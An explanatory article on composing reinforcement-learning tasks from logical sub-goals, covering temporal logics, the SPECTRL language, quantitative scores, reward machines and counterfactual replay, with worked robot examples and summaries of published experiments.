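# Reward shaping and specification languages for composing reinforcement-learning tasks from logical sub-goals

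## Reinforcement learning, rewards and temporal logic

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and it adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can over time. To give the agent a particular task, a person therefore has to express that task as rewards. This is often easy for a single goal but hard for a task with several stages and a few prohibitions. Since the 1990s researchers have worked on an alternative in which a person writes the task as a logical formula, made up of sub-goals ("reach q, then p") and constraints ("never touch O"), and a program derives the rewards from it. A language for writing such formulas is called a specification language. The derived rewards usually include partial credit along the way, which helps the agent learn but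 is not the point of the task. Adding this partial credit is called reward shaping.

### States, actions and returns

The standard model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process (MDP). *SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that learn from formulas, writes it as a tuple $(S, A, P, r, \gamma, d_0)$. $S$ is the set of environment states and $A$ is the set of actions. $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, $r(s, a)$ is the reward for taking $a$ in $s$, and $d_0$ gives the probability of each starting state. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent does not know $P$, so it has to learn what its actions do by trying them, which separates reinforcement learning from planning with a known model.

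"Markov" means that the probability of what happens next depends only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto's textbook, in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, treats this as a restriction on the state, which must include everything about the past that affects the future. A robot's state, for example, may need to include its speed and battery charge as well as its position.

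A policy $\pi$ is the rule by which the agent acts. In its simplest form it gives each action a probability in the current state, $\pi(a \mid s)$, but a policy may also read the whole history so far. Following a policy produces a sequence of rewards $r_0, r_1, r_2, \dots$, and the return is their discounted sum:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the return, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return, $\pi^* \in \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi[G]$, where the expectation averages over randomness in the environment and the policy. A finite MDP with discounted rewards always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state.

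### Two robots that need a memory

*A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani, 2020) gives the example of a robot that must reach a place q and then a place p, while avoiding an obstacle O and keeping some fuel. The robot could be a quadcopter that flies to q, takes a photograph and returns to its owner at p, without hitting a building or draining its battery. The state is the robot's position and remaining fuel, and the action is a velocity with an upper limit. "Reach q" means entering a small box around q, since a robot in continuous space will almost never hit a point exactly.

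*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) uses an office robot as its running example. The robot moves on a grid, one cell up, down, left or right at a time. Some cells hold coffee, mail, an office or a decoration, and the robot picks up coffee, delivers it or breaks a decoration by stepping on the relevant cell. Its task is to bring coffee to the office without breaking any decorations. It receives a reward of 1 if it succeeds, and breaking a decoration ends the run with no reward.

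Suppose the designer of the q-then-p robot uses a reward that depends only on the current state and action. The robot then receives the same reward for arriving at p whether or not it has been to q. If only p is rewarded, the robot has no reason to visit q. If q is rewarded as well, the robot can go to p first and q afterwards, or stay at q and collect the same reward repeatedly. In some layouts, certain reward values will still happen to lead the robot along the right path. But the reward cannot depend on whether the robot has completed the task, because the state does not record whether it has been to q.

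*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) follows the office robot cell by cell. The robot starts at (4, 6), steps left onto the coffee cell at (3, 6), returns to (4, 6), and goes down twice, through (4, 5), into the office at (4, 4). The last move earns 1. A robot that starts in the same place and just walks down twice makes the same last move, from (4, 5) to (4, 4), but it carries no coffee and should earn 0. A reward function of state and action can assign only one value to that move. Similarly, a policy that reads only the position gives the same answer on both visits to (4, 6), but the successful robot has to go left on the first visit and down on the second.

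A reward that depends on the history in this way is non-Markovian. We can make it Markovian by adding the missing fact to the state. Let $m$ be 0 until the robot has coffee and 1 afterwards, and let the state be the pair of position and $m$. A reward of 1 for entering the office when $m = 1$ is then Markovian, and a policy can go left at (4, 6) when $m = 0$ and down when $m = 1$. This doubles the number of states. Toro Icarte and colleagues generalise the bit $m$ to a reward machine, a small finite-state machine that stores the memory and outputs the reward.

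In *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996), Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove considered an agent that should be rewarded for delivering coffee only if somebody had asked for it. They noted that extending the state by hand to record such history takes considerable cleverness, especially if the state is to stay small. They gave an algorithm that takes a temporal formula and adds the relevant history to the state automatically.

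Markov rewards can also fail to capture tasks besides those that depend on order. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that for some pairs of task and environment, no Markov reward captures the task. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the position and the agent may choose any of the four directions. A smaller example has two states and two actions, and the agent must use a different action in each state. If both ways of doing this earn the maximum, then either action is as good as the other in either state, so an agent that uses the same action everywhere also earns the maximum. Abel and colleagues also drew tasks at random, mostly in environments with four states and three actions, and under nearly every setting some of the tasks had no suitable reward. These tasks were random sets of policies, which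 nobody would ask for, so I would not read much into the exact fractions. The same-direction task is more informative, and here too, adding one remembered fact to the state, the direction of the first move, makes a suitable reward possible.

### Propositions and temporal operators

The vocabulary of a formula consists of propositions, which are statements that are true or false of a state, such as "the robot is at q". A labelling function $L$ maps each state to the set of propositions that are true in it, though some papers define it on the whole transition, including the action and the next state. Applying $L$ throughout a run of the agent gives a sequence of such sets, called the trace. The successful coffee run above has the trace { }, {coffee}, { }, { }, {office}. In a simulator, the labelling function can be a line of code. For example, Jothimurugan and colleagues count the robot as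 being at q when each of its coordinates is within 1 of q's. On a physical robot, the labelling function is a sensor or a trained model, and these make mistakes. Parac and colleagues regard the assumption of a perfect labelling function as a key limitation of most work that learns reward machines from data.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a logic for such traces. It comes from Pnueli's *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (1977), a paper on proving computer programs correct. An LTL formula combines propositions with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and temporal operators, four of which matter here.

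| Operator | Written | True when | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| eventually | F φ | φ holds now or at some later step | F q: the robot reaches q at some point |
| always | G φ | φ holds now and at every later step | G ¬O: the robot never enters O |
| next | X φ | φ holds one step from now | X office: the robot's next step takes it into the office |
| until | ψ U φ | φ holds at some step, and ψ holds at every step before it | ¬decoration U office: the robot reaches the office and steps on no decoration before that |

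Many familiar reinforcement learning tasks can be written as one-line temporal logic formulas. Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, write driving a car to the top of a hill as F goal, and picking up a taxi passenger and then delivering them as F (pickup ∧ F delivery). Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, write swinging up a pendulum and keeping it there as F G up, which means that from some point on, the pendulum is always up.

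The q-then-p robot's task combines an ordered pair of goals with a standing constraint:

$$\mathsf{F}(q \wedge \mathsf{F}\,p) \;\wedge\; \mathsf{G}(\neg O \wedge \mathit{fuel})$$

where *fuel* is true as long as the tank is not empty. Small choices in such a formula matter. This one allows the robot to pass through p before it has been to q, provided it comes back; to rule that out, one adds ¬p U q. And because LTL describes infinite sequences, the "always" requires fuel for ever, long after the robot has finished, when the person writing it probably meant "until you get to p". The coffee task, with $c$ for coffee, $o$ for office and $d$ for a decoration, reads better with "until":

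$$\neg d \;\mathsf{U}\; (c \wedge (\neg d \;\mathsf{U}\; o))$$

Jothimurugan and colleagues avoid the problems of infinite runs by evaluating specifications on finite ones. Their language, SPECTRL, has four constructs in place of LTL's operators.

### Return and satisfaction probability

Every run either satisfies a specification or violates it. This gives the agent something to maximise that involves no reward at all, the satisfaction probability:

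$$J_\varphi(\pi) = \Pr_{\tau \sim \pi}(\tau \models \varphi)$$

Here $\tau$ is a run that the policy $\pi$ produces, and $\tau \models \varphi$ means that the trace of this run satisfies the formula $\varphi$. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026) lists this objective separately from the expected discounted return. The two can rank policies differently. With a discount factor of 0.9, a coffee route that takes ten steps and breaks a decoration one time in ten has an expected return of about 0.31, against 0.12 for a twenty-step route that never fails.

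As Bansal points out in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, a reward function is meaningful only for the states and actions it was defined over. A formula mentions only propositions, so it applies in any environment that has a labelling function for them. However, Yang and colleagues note that the best policy for an LTL formula generally has to depend on the history, so replacing the reward with a satisfaction probability does not remove the need for memory.

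### Why researchers turned to logic

A careful designer could write a reward for either robot by hand, with the memory bit included, but that single number would have to weigh the value of reaching q against the harm of touching O and the risk of an empty tank. Littman and colleagues observe that rewards work best when every outcome can be measured in a common unit such as time, money or energy, and that a scuffed wall or a clean fork on the floor has no obvious value in such a unit. Numbers that work in one environment may also need changing in the next, which means more rounds of training and adjustment.

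A reward of 1 for finishing and 0 otherwise describes the task correctly, but an agent that acts at random may almost never finish, and it has nothing to learn from until it does. Designers therefore add bonuses for partial progress, such as getting closer to q or reaching q without p. Sutton and Barto advise against rewarding sub-goals. In their example, a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might find a way to capture them and still lose the game. Jothimurugan and colleagues also describe bookkeeping problems, such as keeping the agent from collecting the same bonus twice and handling sub-goals that it can reach in several ways.

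Abel and colleagues distinguish two roles of reward, defining the task and laying a trail of "bread crumbs" to guide the learner. A hand-written reward mixes the two. With a specification, the formula defines the task and a program generates the guiding rewards, so anyone can check the trained agent against the formula regardless of the bonuses it received during training. Instructions in plain English would be easier to write, but Guo and colleagues note that they can be ambiguous, which makes it hard to verify that an agent has followed them.

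### From formula to policy

A person first chooses the propositions and writes the labelling function and the formula. A program then translates the formula into an automaton, a finite-state machine that reads the label at each step and changes state when something relevant happens. For the q-then-p robot, four states are enough: q still to come, q done, finished, and failed. The learning system adds the automaton's state to the environment's, as with the bit $m$ above. This makes the task Markovian, so the policy needs no memory beyond the enlarged state. The system then attaches rewards to progress through the automaton and runs an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) describes the conversion to an automaton as the standard approach for LTL.

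Bansal judges that methods that turn the specification into rewards mostly learn good policies in finite environments, and in continuous ones when the task is simple. On longer tasks they tend to be greedy. Given a choice between two sub-goals, the agent learns to reach the easier one, even if no direct path leads from it to the next sub-goal. Compositional methods instead split the formula into sub-tasks, such as getting from the start to q and from q to p. They learn a policy for each sub-task and plan over the whole formula to decide which policies to chain.

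## How a specification language builds a task from sub-goals

All four constructs of SPECTRL start from predicates. The smallest ones, which Jothimurugan and colleagues call atomic predicates, are propositions that the user supplies as ordinary functions of the state. "Reach q" is one, and "avoid O", which is true outside the rectangle O, is another. "And" and "or" join atomic predicates into larger ones. The language has no "not", but the user may supply any function at all, so a predicate like "avoid O" can do the same work. With $p$ for an atomic predicate and $b$ for any predicate, the rule for building predicates is

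$$b ::= p \mid (b_1 \wedge b_2) \mid (b_1 \vee b_2)$$

The sign "::=" means "has one of these forms". A specification, written $\phi$, takes one of the four forms in the table below. Three of them contain smaller specifications, so specifications can nest inside each other.

| Construct | A run satisfies it when |
|---|---|
| achieve b | b is true at some step |
| φ ensuring b | the run satisfies φ, and b is true at every step |
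| φ₁ ; φ₂ | some cut splits the run into a first part that satisfies φ₁ and a second part that satisfies φ₂ |
| φ₁ or φ₂ | the run satisfies at least one of the two |

The q-then-p robot's task becomes

$$(\text{achieve reach } q \,;\ \text{achieve reach } p)\ \text{ensuring}\ (\text{avoid } O \wedge \mathit{fuel} > 0)$$

A constraint applies to the expression to the left of its `ensuring`. Like the LTL version, this formula lets the robot pass through p on its way to q. The user can forbid that by adding a second constraint to the first leg only, writing `(achieve reach q ensuring avoid p) ; achieve reach p`. The outer constraint also applies until the last step of the run, so a robot that reaches p and then uses up its remaining fuel fails the task. Adding `; achieve true` at the end, where `true` is a predicate that every state satisfies, lifts the constraint once the robot has reached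 p.

"Or" lets the robot choose between sub-goals. In one of Jothimurugan and colleagues' test tasks, the robot must reach either (5, 10) or (10, 0), then (10, 10), while staying out of a square in the middle. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (2025) describes the language as consisting of all Boolean and sequential combinations of reach-avoid tasks, in which the robot must reach one place while avoiding another.

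### A score for every run

So that failed runs can earn partial credit, SPECTRL also has a numerical reading, called its quantitative semantics. The user gives each atomic predicate a score that is positive exactly when the predicate is true and that grows with the degree to which it holds. For "reach q" the score is 1 minus the distance to q, and for "avoid O" it is the distance to O. Inside predicates, "and" takes the minimum of two scores and "or" takes the maximum. For a run $\tau$ with states $s_0, \dots, s_{t-1}$, the score $\rho$ of a specification follows from four rules:

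$$\begin{aligned}
\rho(\text{achieve } b,\ \tau) &= \max_{i<t}\ \rho(b, s_i) \\
\rho(\phi \text{ ensuring } b,\ \tau) &= \min\{\rho(\phi, \tau),\ \rho(b, s_0), \dots, \rho(b, s_{t-1})\} \\
\rho(\phi_1 ; \phi_2,\ \tau) &= \max_{i<t}\ \min\{\rho(\phi_1, \tau_{0:i}),\ \rho(\phi_2, \tau_{i:t})\} \\
\rho(\phi_1 \text{ or } \phi_2,\ \tau) &= \max\{\rho(\phi_1, \tau),\ \rho(\phi_2, \tau)\}
\end{aligned}$$

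The result is positive exactly when the run satisfies the specification.

Suppose the robot comes within 0.6 of q, which scores 0.4, and later within 0.3 of p, which scores 0.7. Its smallest distance from the obstacle is 0.2, and its lowest fuel level is 3 units. The best cut falls between the two visits, so the sequence scores min(0.4, 0.7) = 0.4. The constraint also includes the obstacle distance and fuel level in the minimum, so the run scores min(0.4, 0.2, 3) = 0.2.

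The rule for sequences also handles a robot that reaches the sub-goals in the wrong order. Suppose the task is to reach q and then p, which are 10 apart, but the robot starts at p, flies straight to q in short steps and stops there. Cutting the run at the end gives the first part a good score for q, but the second part never comes near p. The best cut is halfway, where the robot is 5 from each, and the run scores about −4. A robot that hovers at the midpoint for the whole run gets the same score.

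The best cut is known only after the run ends, but the robot has to decide during the flight whether it has finished with q, so SPECTRL adds a task monitor to the state.

### Only the worst part counts

In the worked example, the obstacle clearance of 0.2 determines the score. If the robot flies to the exact centre of q, raising that part from 0.4 to 1, the total stays at 0.2. It could also waste 2.8 units of fuel without lowering the score. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) calls this masking, because the other parts of the formula contribute nothing to the score. In a related effect, which it calls locality, the value at a single moment determines the result, however the robot behaved the rest of the time.

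*Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (Li, Vasile and Belta, 2016) treats the same property as a strength. It introduces truncated LTL (TLTL), a language for robot tasks that also scores runs with minima and maxima, and argues that the minimum directs the agent's effort to the part of the task that is holding it back. This works if the lowest number belongs to the part that most needs attention, which depends on the units used to measure each part.

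If the obstacle sensor reports centimetres while everything else stays in metres, the clearance of 0.2 becomes 20, and the lowest number is now the 0.4 for q. Every sign stays the same, so no verdict changes. But training now rewards the robot for flying closer to the centre of q, and clearance doesn't affect the reward until the gap is below 0.4 centimetres.

Li and colleagues had this problem with a real robot arm, whose gripper position ranged from 0 to 100 while its distances were fractions of a metre. They rescaled the gripper's scores by hand, and warned that without rescaling an agent may pursue only one sub-task. *Learning Model Checking and the Kernel Trick for Signal Temporal Logic* (2022) gives a more extreme example. For a signal that stays between −3 and 3, the predicates $x \ge 10$ and $x \ge 10^7$ are both always false, yet their scores differ by a factor of about a million.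 The paper's remedy is to pass each score through tanh, which squeezes it between −1 and 1 and keeps its sign. But the squeezed score is nearly flat far from the threshold, so an agent that moves from 7 units short of its goal to 6 units short raises its score by only about 0.00001, which gives it very little to learn from.

### Minimum or weighted sum

The usual way to combine several aims in a reward is to add them up with weights. With equal weights, the run above, with its scores of 0.4, 0.7, 0.2 and 3, totals 4.3. A short cut that goes 0.5 deep into the obstacle, counted as a clearance of −0.5, but saves 2 units of fuel totals 5.6, so the saved fuel outweighs the collision. Under the minimum rule, the short cut scores −0.5 however much fuel it saves. A weight of 3 on clearance puts the careful run ahead by 4.7 to 4.6, but a short cut that saves 3 units of fuel would again score higher.

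Li and colleagues compared a reward built from a TLTL formula with a weighted sum by training a Baxter robot arm to put a slice of bread in a toaster. The formula required the arm never to hit the table or the toaster, to reach the slot eventually, to keep the gripper closed until then, and to keep it open afterwards. The weighted sum combined the distance to the slot, the distance to the toaster and the gripper position, using three hand-tuned coefficients. It had the advantage of giving credit for every part all the time. After training, the arm with the TLTL reward succeeded in all ten trials, while the arm with the weighted sum never learned when to open its gripper.

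That result comes from one task on one robot, and Li and colleagues could not search the coefficients exhaustively on physical hardware, so better ones may exist. In simulation, a well-tuned weighted sum did about as well as TLTL when an arm had to reach a single goal among obstacles. TLTL did much better when the arm had to visit three goals in order, but that comparison used the TLTL score, which favours the agent trained on it.

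Taking the minimum also prevents trade-offs only within a single run. Reinforcement learning maximises an average over many runs, so a high score in one run can offset a violation in another. A policy that scores 0.9 in half its runs and −0.3 in the other half averages 0.3 and violates the formula half the time, yet it ranks above a policy that always scores 0.2 and satisfies the formula every time. For this reason, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, use the expected score only as an extra measure of performance alongside the satisfaction probability and do not optimise it.

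### What SPECTRL leaves out

LTL over finite runs, usually written LTLf, has all of LTL's operators and evaluates them up to the last step of the run. TLTL has nearly the same operators, plus a "then" operator, and its predicates are inequalities such as "the distance to the goal is less than 0.2". Both languages let the user negate a whole formula, make one formula a condition of another, or put "always" inside "eventually".

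SPECTRL can reproduce some of this. Li and colleagues' "eventually stay at the goal for good" becomes "achieve true ; (achieve goal ensuring goal)", which requires a point in the run after which the robot never leaves the goal. But SPECTRL's runs are finite, and it has no loops. It can express three rounds of patrol between q and p as a chain of six sub-goals, but not a patrol that continues for as long as the robot is running. Nor can it express a standing rule such as "every time you leave the dock, be back within 30 steps" if the number of departures has no limit.

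SPECTRL's limits on what it can express disappear in principle when the number of steps is fixed. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) proves that SPECTRL can express any specification whose truth depends only on the first $H$ steps, by listing the acceptable sequences. In practice, there may be far too many sequences to list. Two propositions have four combinations of truth values at each step, so a run of 40 steps has $4^{40}$ possible sequences, about $10^{24}$.

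Jothimurugan and colleagues restricted the language so that a program could generate partial credit from the formula. Without loops, a run can only move forward through the stages of its task, so the program can give more credit for later stages. On a patrol, however, the robot keeps returning to the first stage, so there is no clear measure of its progress. The same structure lets *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (2021) turn each formula into an abstract graph of sub-tasks.

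### Deadlines

Signal temporal logic (STL) puts a time interval on its operators. $\mathsf{F}_{[0,30]}\,b$ means that $b$ becomes true within 30 time units, and STL scores runs using the same minima and maxima as SPECTRL. Li and colleagues objected that STL requires a time bound on every operator. To have a robot put a beer in the fridge, a user would have to decide how long opening the door may take, and a bad guess could make a feasible task impossible. Bozkurt and colleagues use a version that allows infinite intervals, which meets this objection.

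Bozkurt and colleagues tested reward machines built from signal temporal logic (STL) formulas on five simulated systems, from a cart with a pole to a robotic hand. The formula required a single coordinate $x$ to go above 3, then below −3, and always stay between −6 and 6. A harder version also required $x$ to be back between −2 and 2 within 30 steps of every visit to either target. Some agents received the STL score as their reward and used either a stack of past observations or a recurrent network as memory. These agents did much worse once the deadline was added. Agents with a reward machine satisfied the formula at or near the best possible rate in both versions. In the harder version, every visit starts a new timer, so the reward machine needs a growing list of timers, which was capped at 50. Since the two groups of agents differed in both reward and memory, the experiment does not separate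 the effects of reward from those of memory.

Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, use short STL formulas as triggers inside reward machines that they write by hand. In their cart-pole task, a cart had to balance a pole, visit region A on the left and then stay in region B on the right. The machine paid 1 per step at first, 2 after A and 10 in B. Some trained carts stayed on the left and collected 2 per step. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues then added the formula

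$$\mathsf{F}_{[100,200]}\,\mathsf{G}_{[0,300]}\,(x < 0)$$

which is true if the cart, from some moment between steps 100 and 200, stays left of centre for 300 steps. Ending the run whenever this happened cured the problem. All ten training runs now reached a total reward of about 3,000, where the stuck policies had earned around 800. This framework adds up the rewards of several machines with weights, so the difficulty of choosing weights comes back. In a highway-driving test, Gómez Ruiz and colleagues balanced speed, safety and lane choice by adjusting the rewards and penalties.

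### Graded truth and richer predicates

*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) gives each LTLf formula a value between 0 and 1. The value of "not A" is 1 minus the value of A, "A and B" takes the minimum of the two values, and "A or B" takes the maximum. Because every proposition must already be between 0 and 1, no part of a formula can outweigh the others just because of its units, but the user still has to choose which measurements correspond to 0 and 1. For a cart with a pole, "balanced" is 1 when the pole is upright and falls to 0 at an angle of 0.209 radians.

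The user can write several formulas and give each a weight. Weights alone would bring back the trade-offs of a weighted sum, so Adalat and Belardinelli add a veto for safety formulas, which a program recognises from their syntax. Once the agent violates a safety formula, it earns nothing, or a fixed penalty, from any formula for the rest of the run. Their example is a self-driving car that runs a red light, which later good behaviour should not make up for.

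The experiments compared the graded rewards with true-or-false rewards from LTLf and with each environment's hand-written reward in 12 standard environments. They measured task completion as a percentage, averaged over training, that the agent never saw.

| Environment | Hand-written | True-or-false | Graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swing up a two-link arm) | 99.07 | 4.84 | 94.77 |
| Pendulum | 74.39 | 45.03 | 72.11 |
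| Mountain Car | 39.82 | 37.04 | 42.28 |
| Taxi | 71.19 | 46.50 | 52.76 |
| Frozen Lake (cross a grid with holes) | 58.86 | 62.16 | 58.96 |

Graded rewards beat true-or-false ones in 11 of the 12 environments, though often by only a point or two, and did worse on Frozen Lake. The hand-written reward beat the graded one in nine. Adalat and Belardinelli found true-or-false signals often simpler to use in small grid worlds, because a plain distance to the goal ignores obstacles and can draw the agent into the wrong area. A graded formula is therefore only as informative as the distances the user puts into it. The completion measure may slightly favor the graded rewards. For the cart with a pole, it averages the same two graded propositions that appear in the formulas.

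Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026), in *Do It for HER*, keep the true-or-false verdict and enrich the predicates instead. In their language a predicate can be a formula of first-order logic, with arithmetic and other kinds of data. A warehouse robot's first sub-goal might be

$$(x - x_o)^2 + (y - y_o)^2 < r^2 \ \wedge\ i = \text{"H123"} \ \wedge\ \mathit{weight} < 10$$

which says that the robot is within $r$ of the object, that the object has the right identifier, and that it weighs less than 10. An off-the-shelf solver checks the formula at each step and takes the place of a hand-written labelling function. The full logic is undecidable, meaning that no program can settle every question about its formulas. Olivieri and colleagues therefore drop the operators that compare a variable's value now with its value at the next step, and they choose theories, such as arithmetic on real numbers,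 that solvers can handle.

Agents still find few rewards under such formulas, so Olivieri and colleagues combined two techniques that create extra training data. One replays each experience as if the agent had been at a different stage of the task. The other, hindsight experience replay, treats the place where a failed run ended as the goal. On four car-parking tasks, with 20 training runs each, the combination was always the best method or close to it, and it was the only one that learned a successful policy on the hardest task. All the methods used the same formulas, so the experiments did not test whether tasks are easier to write in the new language or whether graded scores would have worked as well.

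## Turning a specification into a reward with memory

A program can turn a formula into an automaton by working out, after each step, what part of the formula the agent still has to satisfy. With the coffee formula, ¬d U (c ∧ (¬d U o)), the whole formula remains while the robot walks over empty cells. Once it steps on the coffee cell, only ¬d U o remains, which means the robot must reach the office without stepping on a decoration first. Each distinct remainder becomes a state of the automaton.

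| State | What remains | On coffee | On office | On a decoration | On an empty cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | ¬d U (c ∧ (¬d U o)) | u₁ | u₀ | failed | u₀ |
| u₁ | ¬d U o | u₁ | done | failed | u₁ |

The number of states can grow quickly when sub-goals may come in any order. In one of Toro Icarte and colleagues' test tasks, an agent moving among coloured balls must touch red then green, blue then cyan, and magenta then yellow, and it may interleave the three pairs in any way. Each pair has three stages (waiting for the first ball, waiting for the second, done), so the automaton needs 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 states, and a fourth pair would raise that to 81.

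### The coffee machine, step by step

A reward machine is an automaton of this kind that also outputs rewards. It consists of a finite set of states $U$, a starting state $u_0$, a set of terminal states $F$, and two functions:

$$\delta_u : U \times 2^{\mathcal{P}} \to U \cup F \qquad\qquad \delta_r : U \times 2^{\mathcal{P}} \to \mathbb{R}$$

$2^{\mathcal{P}}$ is the set of all possible labels, where a label is the set of propositions true at a given step. $\delta_u$ gives the next machine state and $\delta_r$ the reward. The coffee machine uses the transitions in the table above and gives a reward of 1 for the transition from u₁ to "done" and 0 for all others.

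On the successful run from (4, 6), the machine goes through these steps:

| Move | Label | Machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| left to (3, 6) | {coffee} | u₀ → u₁ | 0 |
| right to (4, 6) | { } | u₁ → u₁ | 0 |
| down to (4, 5) | { } | u₁ → u₁ | 0 |
| down to (4, 4) | {office} | u₁ → done | 1 |

If the robot instead fetches the coffee and then steps on a decoration, the label {decoration} takes the machine from u₁ to "failed", and the run ends with a total reward of 0. If the robot walks to the office without coffee, the machine stays in u₀ and the run continues, so the robot can still go back for the coffee.

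Toro Icarte and colleagues call this the simple form. In their general form, each machine state outputs a whole reward function of the environment's state and action, which allows terms such as a small penalty for wasted energy at every step. A general machine with one state can express any Markov reward. A machine may also have loops and no terminal states, which suits a patrol that never ends. Its outputs are fixed, but *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) extends the model to tasks with noisy rewards.

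### The product MDP

The agent learns in the product MDP, whose states are pairs $\langle s, u \rangle$ of an environment state and a machine state. While the machine has not yet reached a terminal state, the transition probabilities are

$$P'(\langle s', u' \rangle \mid \langle s, u \rangle, a) = \begin{cases} P(s' \mid s, a) & \text{if } u' = \delta_u(u, L(s, a, s')) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

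The label determines the machine's next state, so all the randomness comes from the environment. Because the reward is Markovian in the product, any standard algorithm applies. A policy earns the same expected return in the product as in the original environment with the machine running alongside.

Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, tested what happens when an agent cannot see the state of the automaton that determines its rewards. Their agents had to visit the letters A, B, C and D on a grid in that order, and the automaton checked the order. Agents that saw the automaton's state learned to succeed every time, with or without extra rewards for intermediate progress. Agents trained on the same specification in an earlier system, RMLGym, could not see that state and did not learn the task reliably in 1,000 episodes.

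### SPECTRL's task monitor

Jothimurugan and colleagues build SPECTRL's automaton, the task monitor, by following the structure of the formula. `achieve b` becomes two states, with a transition that is open when b is true. For a sequence, the compiler connects the final states of the first part's monitor to the second part's monitor. For "or", it merges the starting states of the two monitors. `ensuring b` adds a register (a variable that stores a number) but no states.

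The q-then-p robot's monitor has four states and four registers. Register $x_1$ stores the score for q when the monitor moves on from q, and $x_2$ does the same for p. Register $x_3$ stores the smallest distance to the obstacle so far, and $x_4$ stores the lowest fuel level so far. If the run ends in the final state, the reward is the smallest of the four register values. For the run scored earlier, the registers end at 0.4, 0.7, 0.2 and 3, so the reward is 0.2.

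When the robot enters the box around q, the monitor can either move on immediately or wait. Suppose the robot enters at a distance of 0.9 from the centre, for a score of 0.1, and could be within 0.6 one step later, for a score of 0.4. If the monitor moved on immediately, $x_1$ would be 0.1 and the whole run could score no higher. Waiting would use fuel and one of the robot's 40 steps. The better choice depends on the rest of the flight, so SPECTRL lets the policy decide. Every action has a second part, which selects a transition of the monitor or keeps the monitor where it is. The policy can select a transition only when that transition's condition is true, so it cannot count q as done from outside the box.

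Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that a run satisfies the formula exactly when some series of these choices gives it a positive final reward. A policy that chooses badly can therefore satisfy the formula but receive no positive final reward, for instance by flying through q and p without advancing the monitor.

A reward machine has no such choices, since the label alone determines its next state. It also has no registers, but unlike a task monitor, it can contain loops. Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues point out in *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that SPECTRL's registers record how well the agent has completed each sub-task and kept to each constraint, so that SPECTRL can give partial credit. The registers do not let SPECTRL express more complicated tasks.

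In one of Jothimurugan and colleagues' tests, the robot started at (5, 0) and had to visit (5, 10), return to (5, 0) and then go to (10, 0), so it needed memory to act correctly at (5, 0). SPECTRL's success rate approached 100% in all five training runs on this task, and in four out of five on two longer tasks of the same kind. Policies that saw only the robot's position and fuel did poorly on all three tasks. Those policies also trained without SPECTRL's partial credit, so memory may not explain the whole gap.

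### Replaying each step for every machine state

The product MDP is larger than the original environment, and a learner that treats it like any other MDP has to discover the way to the office twice, once without coffee and once with it. Toro Icarte and colleagues avoid this with a method called counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM). It builds on Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate $q(s, u, a)$ of the return from taking action $a$ in state $\langle s, u \rangle$ and acting optimally afterwards. After each step, Q-learning moves the estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards a better one:

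$$q(s, u, a) \leftarrow q(s, u, a) + \alpha \left[ r + \gamma \max_{a'} q(s', u', a') - q(s, u, a) \right]$$

If the run ends at this step, the term with $\gamma$ drops out. CRM changes the procedure as follows:

1. The agent takes action $a$ in $\langle s, u \rangle$ and arrives in $s'$.
2. The labelling function gives the label of this step.
3. For every non-terminal machine state $\bar{u}$, and not only the real one, the program looks up the next machine state and the reward that this label would have produced.
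4. It updates $q(s, \bar{u}, a)$ for each of them.
5. The agent continues from the real pair $\langle s', u' \rangle$.

Suppose the robot walks from (4, 5) down into the office without coffee. The step earns 0 and leaves the machine in u₀. CRM also replays the step as if the machine had been in u₁, where it would have earned 1 and ended the run. With $\alpha = 0.5$, this replay raises the estimated value of going down at (4, 5) with coffee from 0 to 0.5, although the robot has never carried coffee.

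Q-learning finds an optimal policy in a finite MDP if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the learning rate shrinks suitably. The experiences must also follow the true transition probabilities. Replayed experiences meet this condition because the probability of arriving in $s'$ depends on $s$ and $a$, not on the machine state. The proof for Q-learning therefore applies to CRM unchanged.

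This works because the machine state only records progress through the task and does not affect what the robot's actions do. If a full cup made the robot walk more slowly, the cup would have to be part of $s$, and replaying a step taken without the cup would teach the robot nothing about walking with one.

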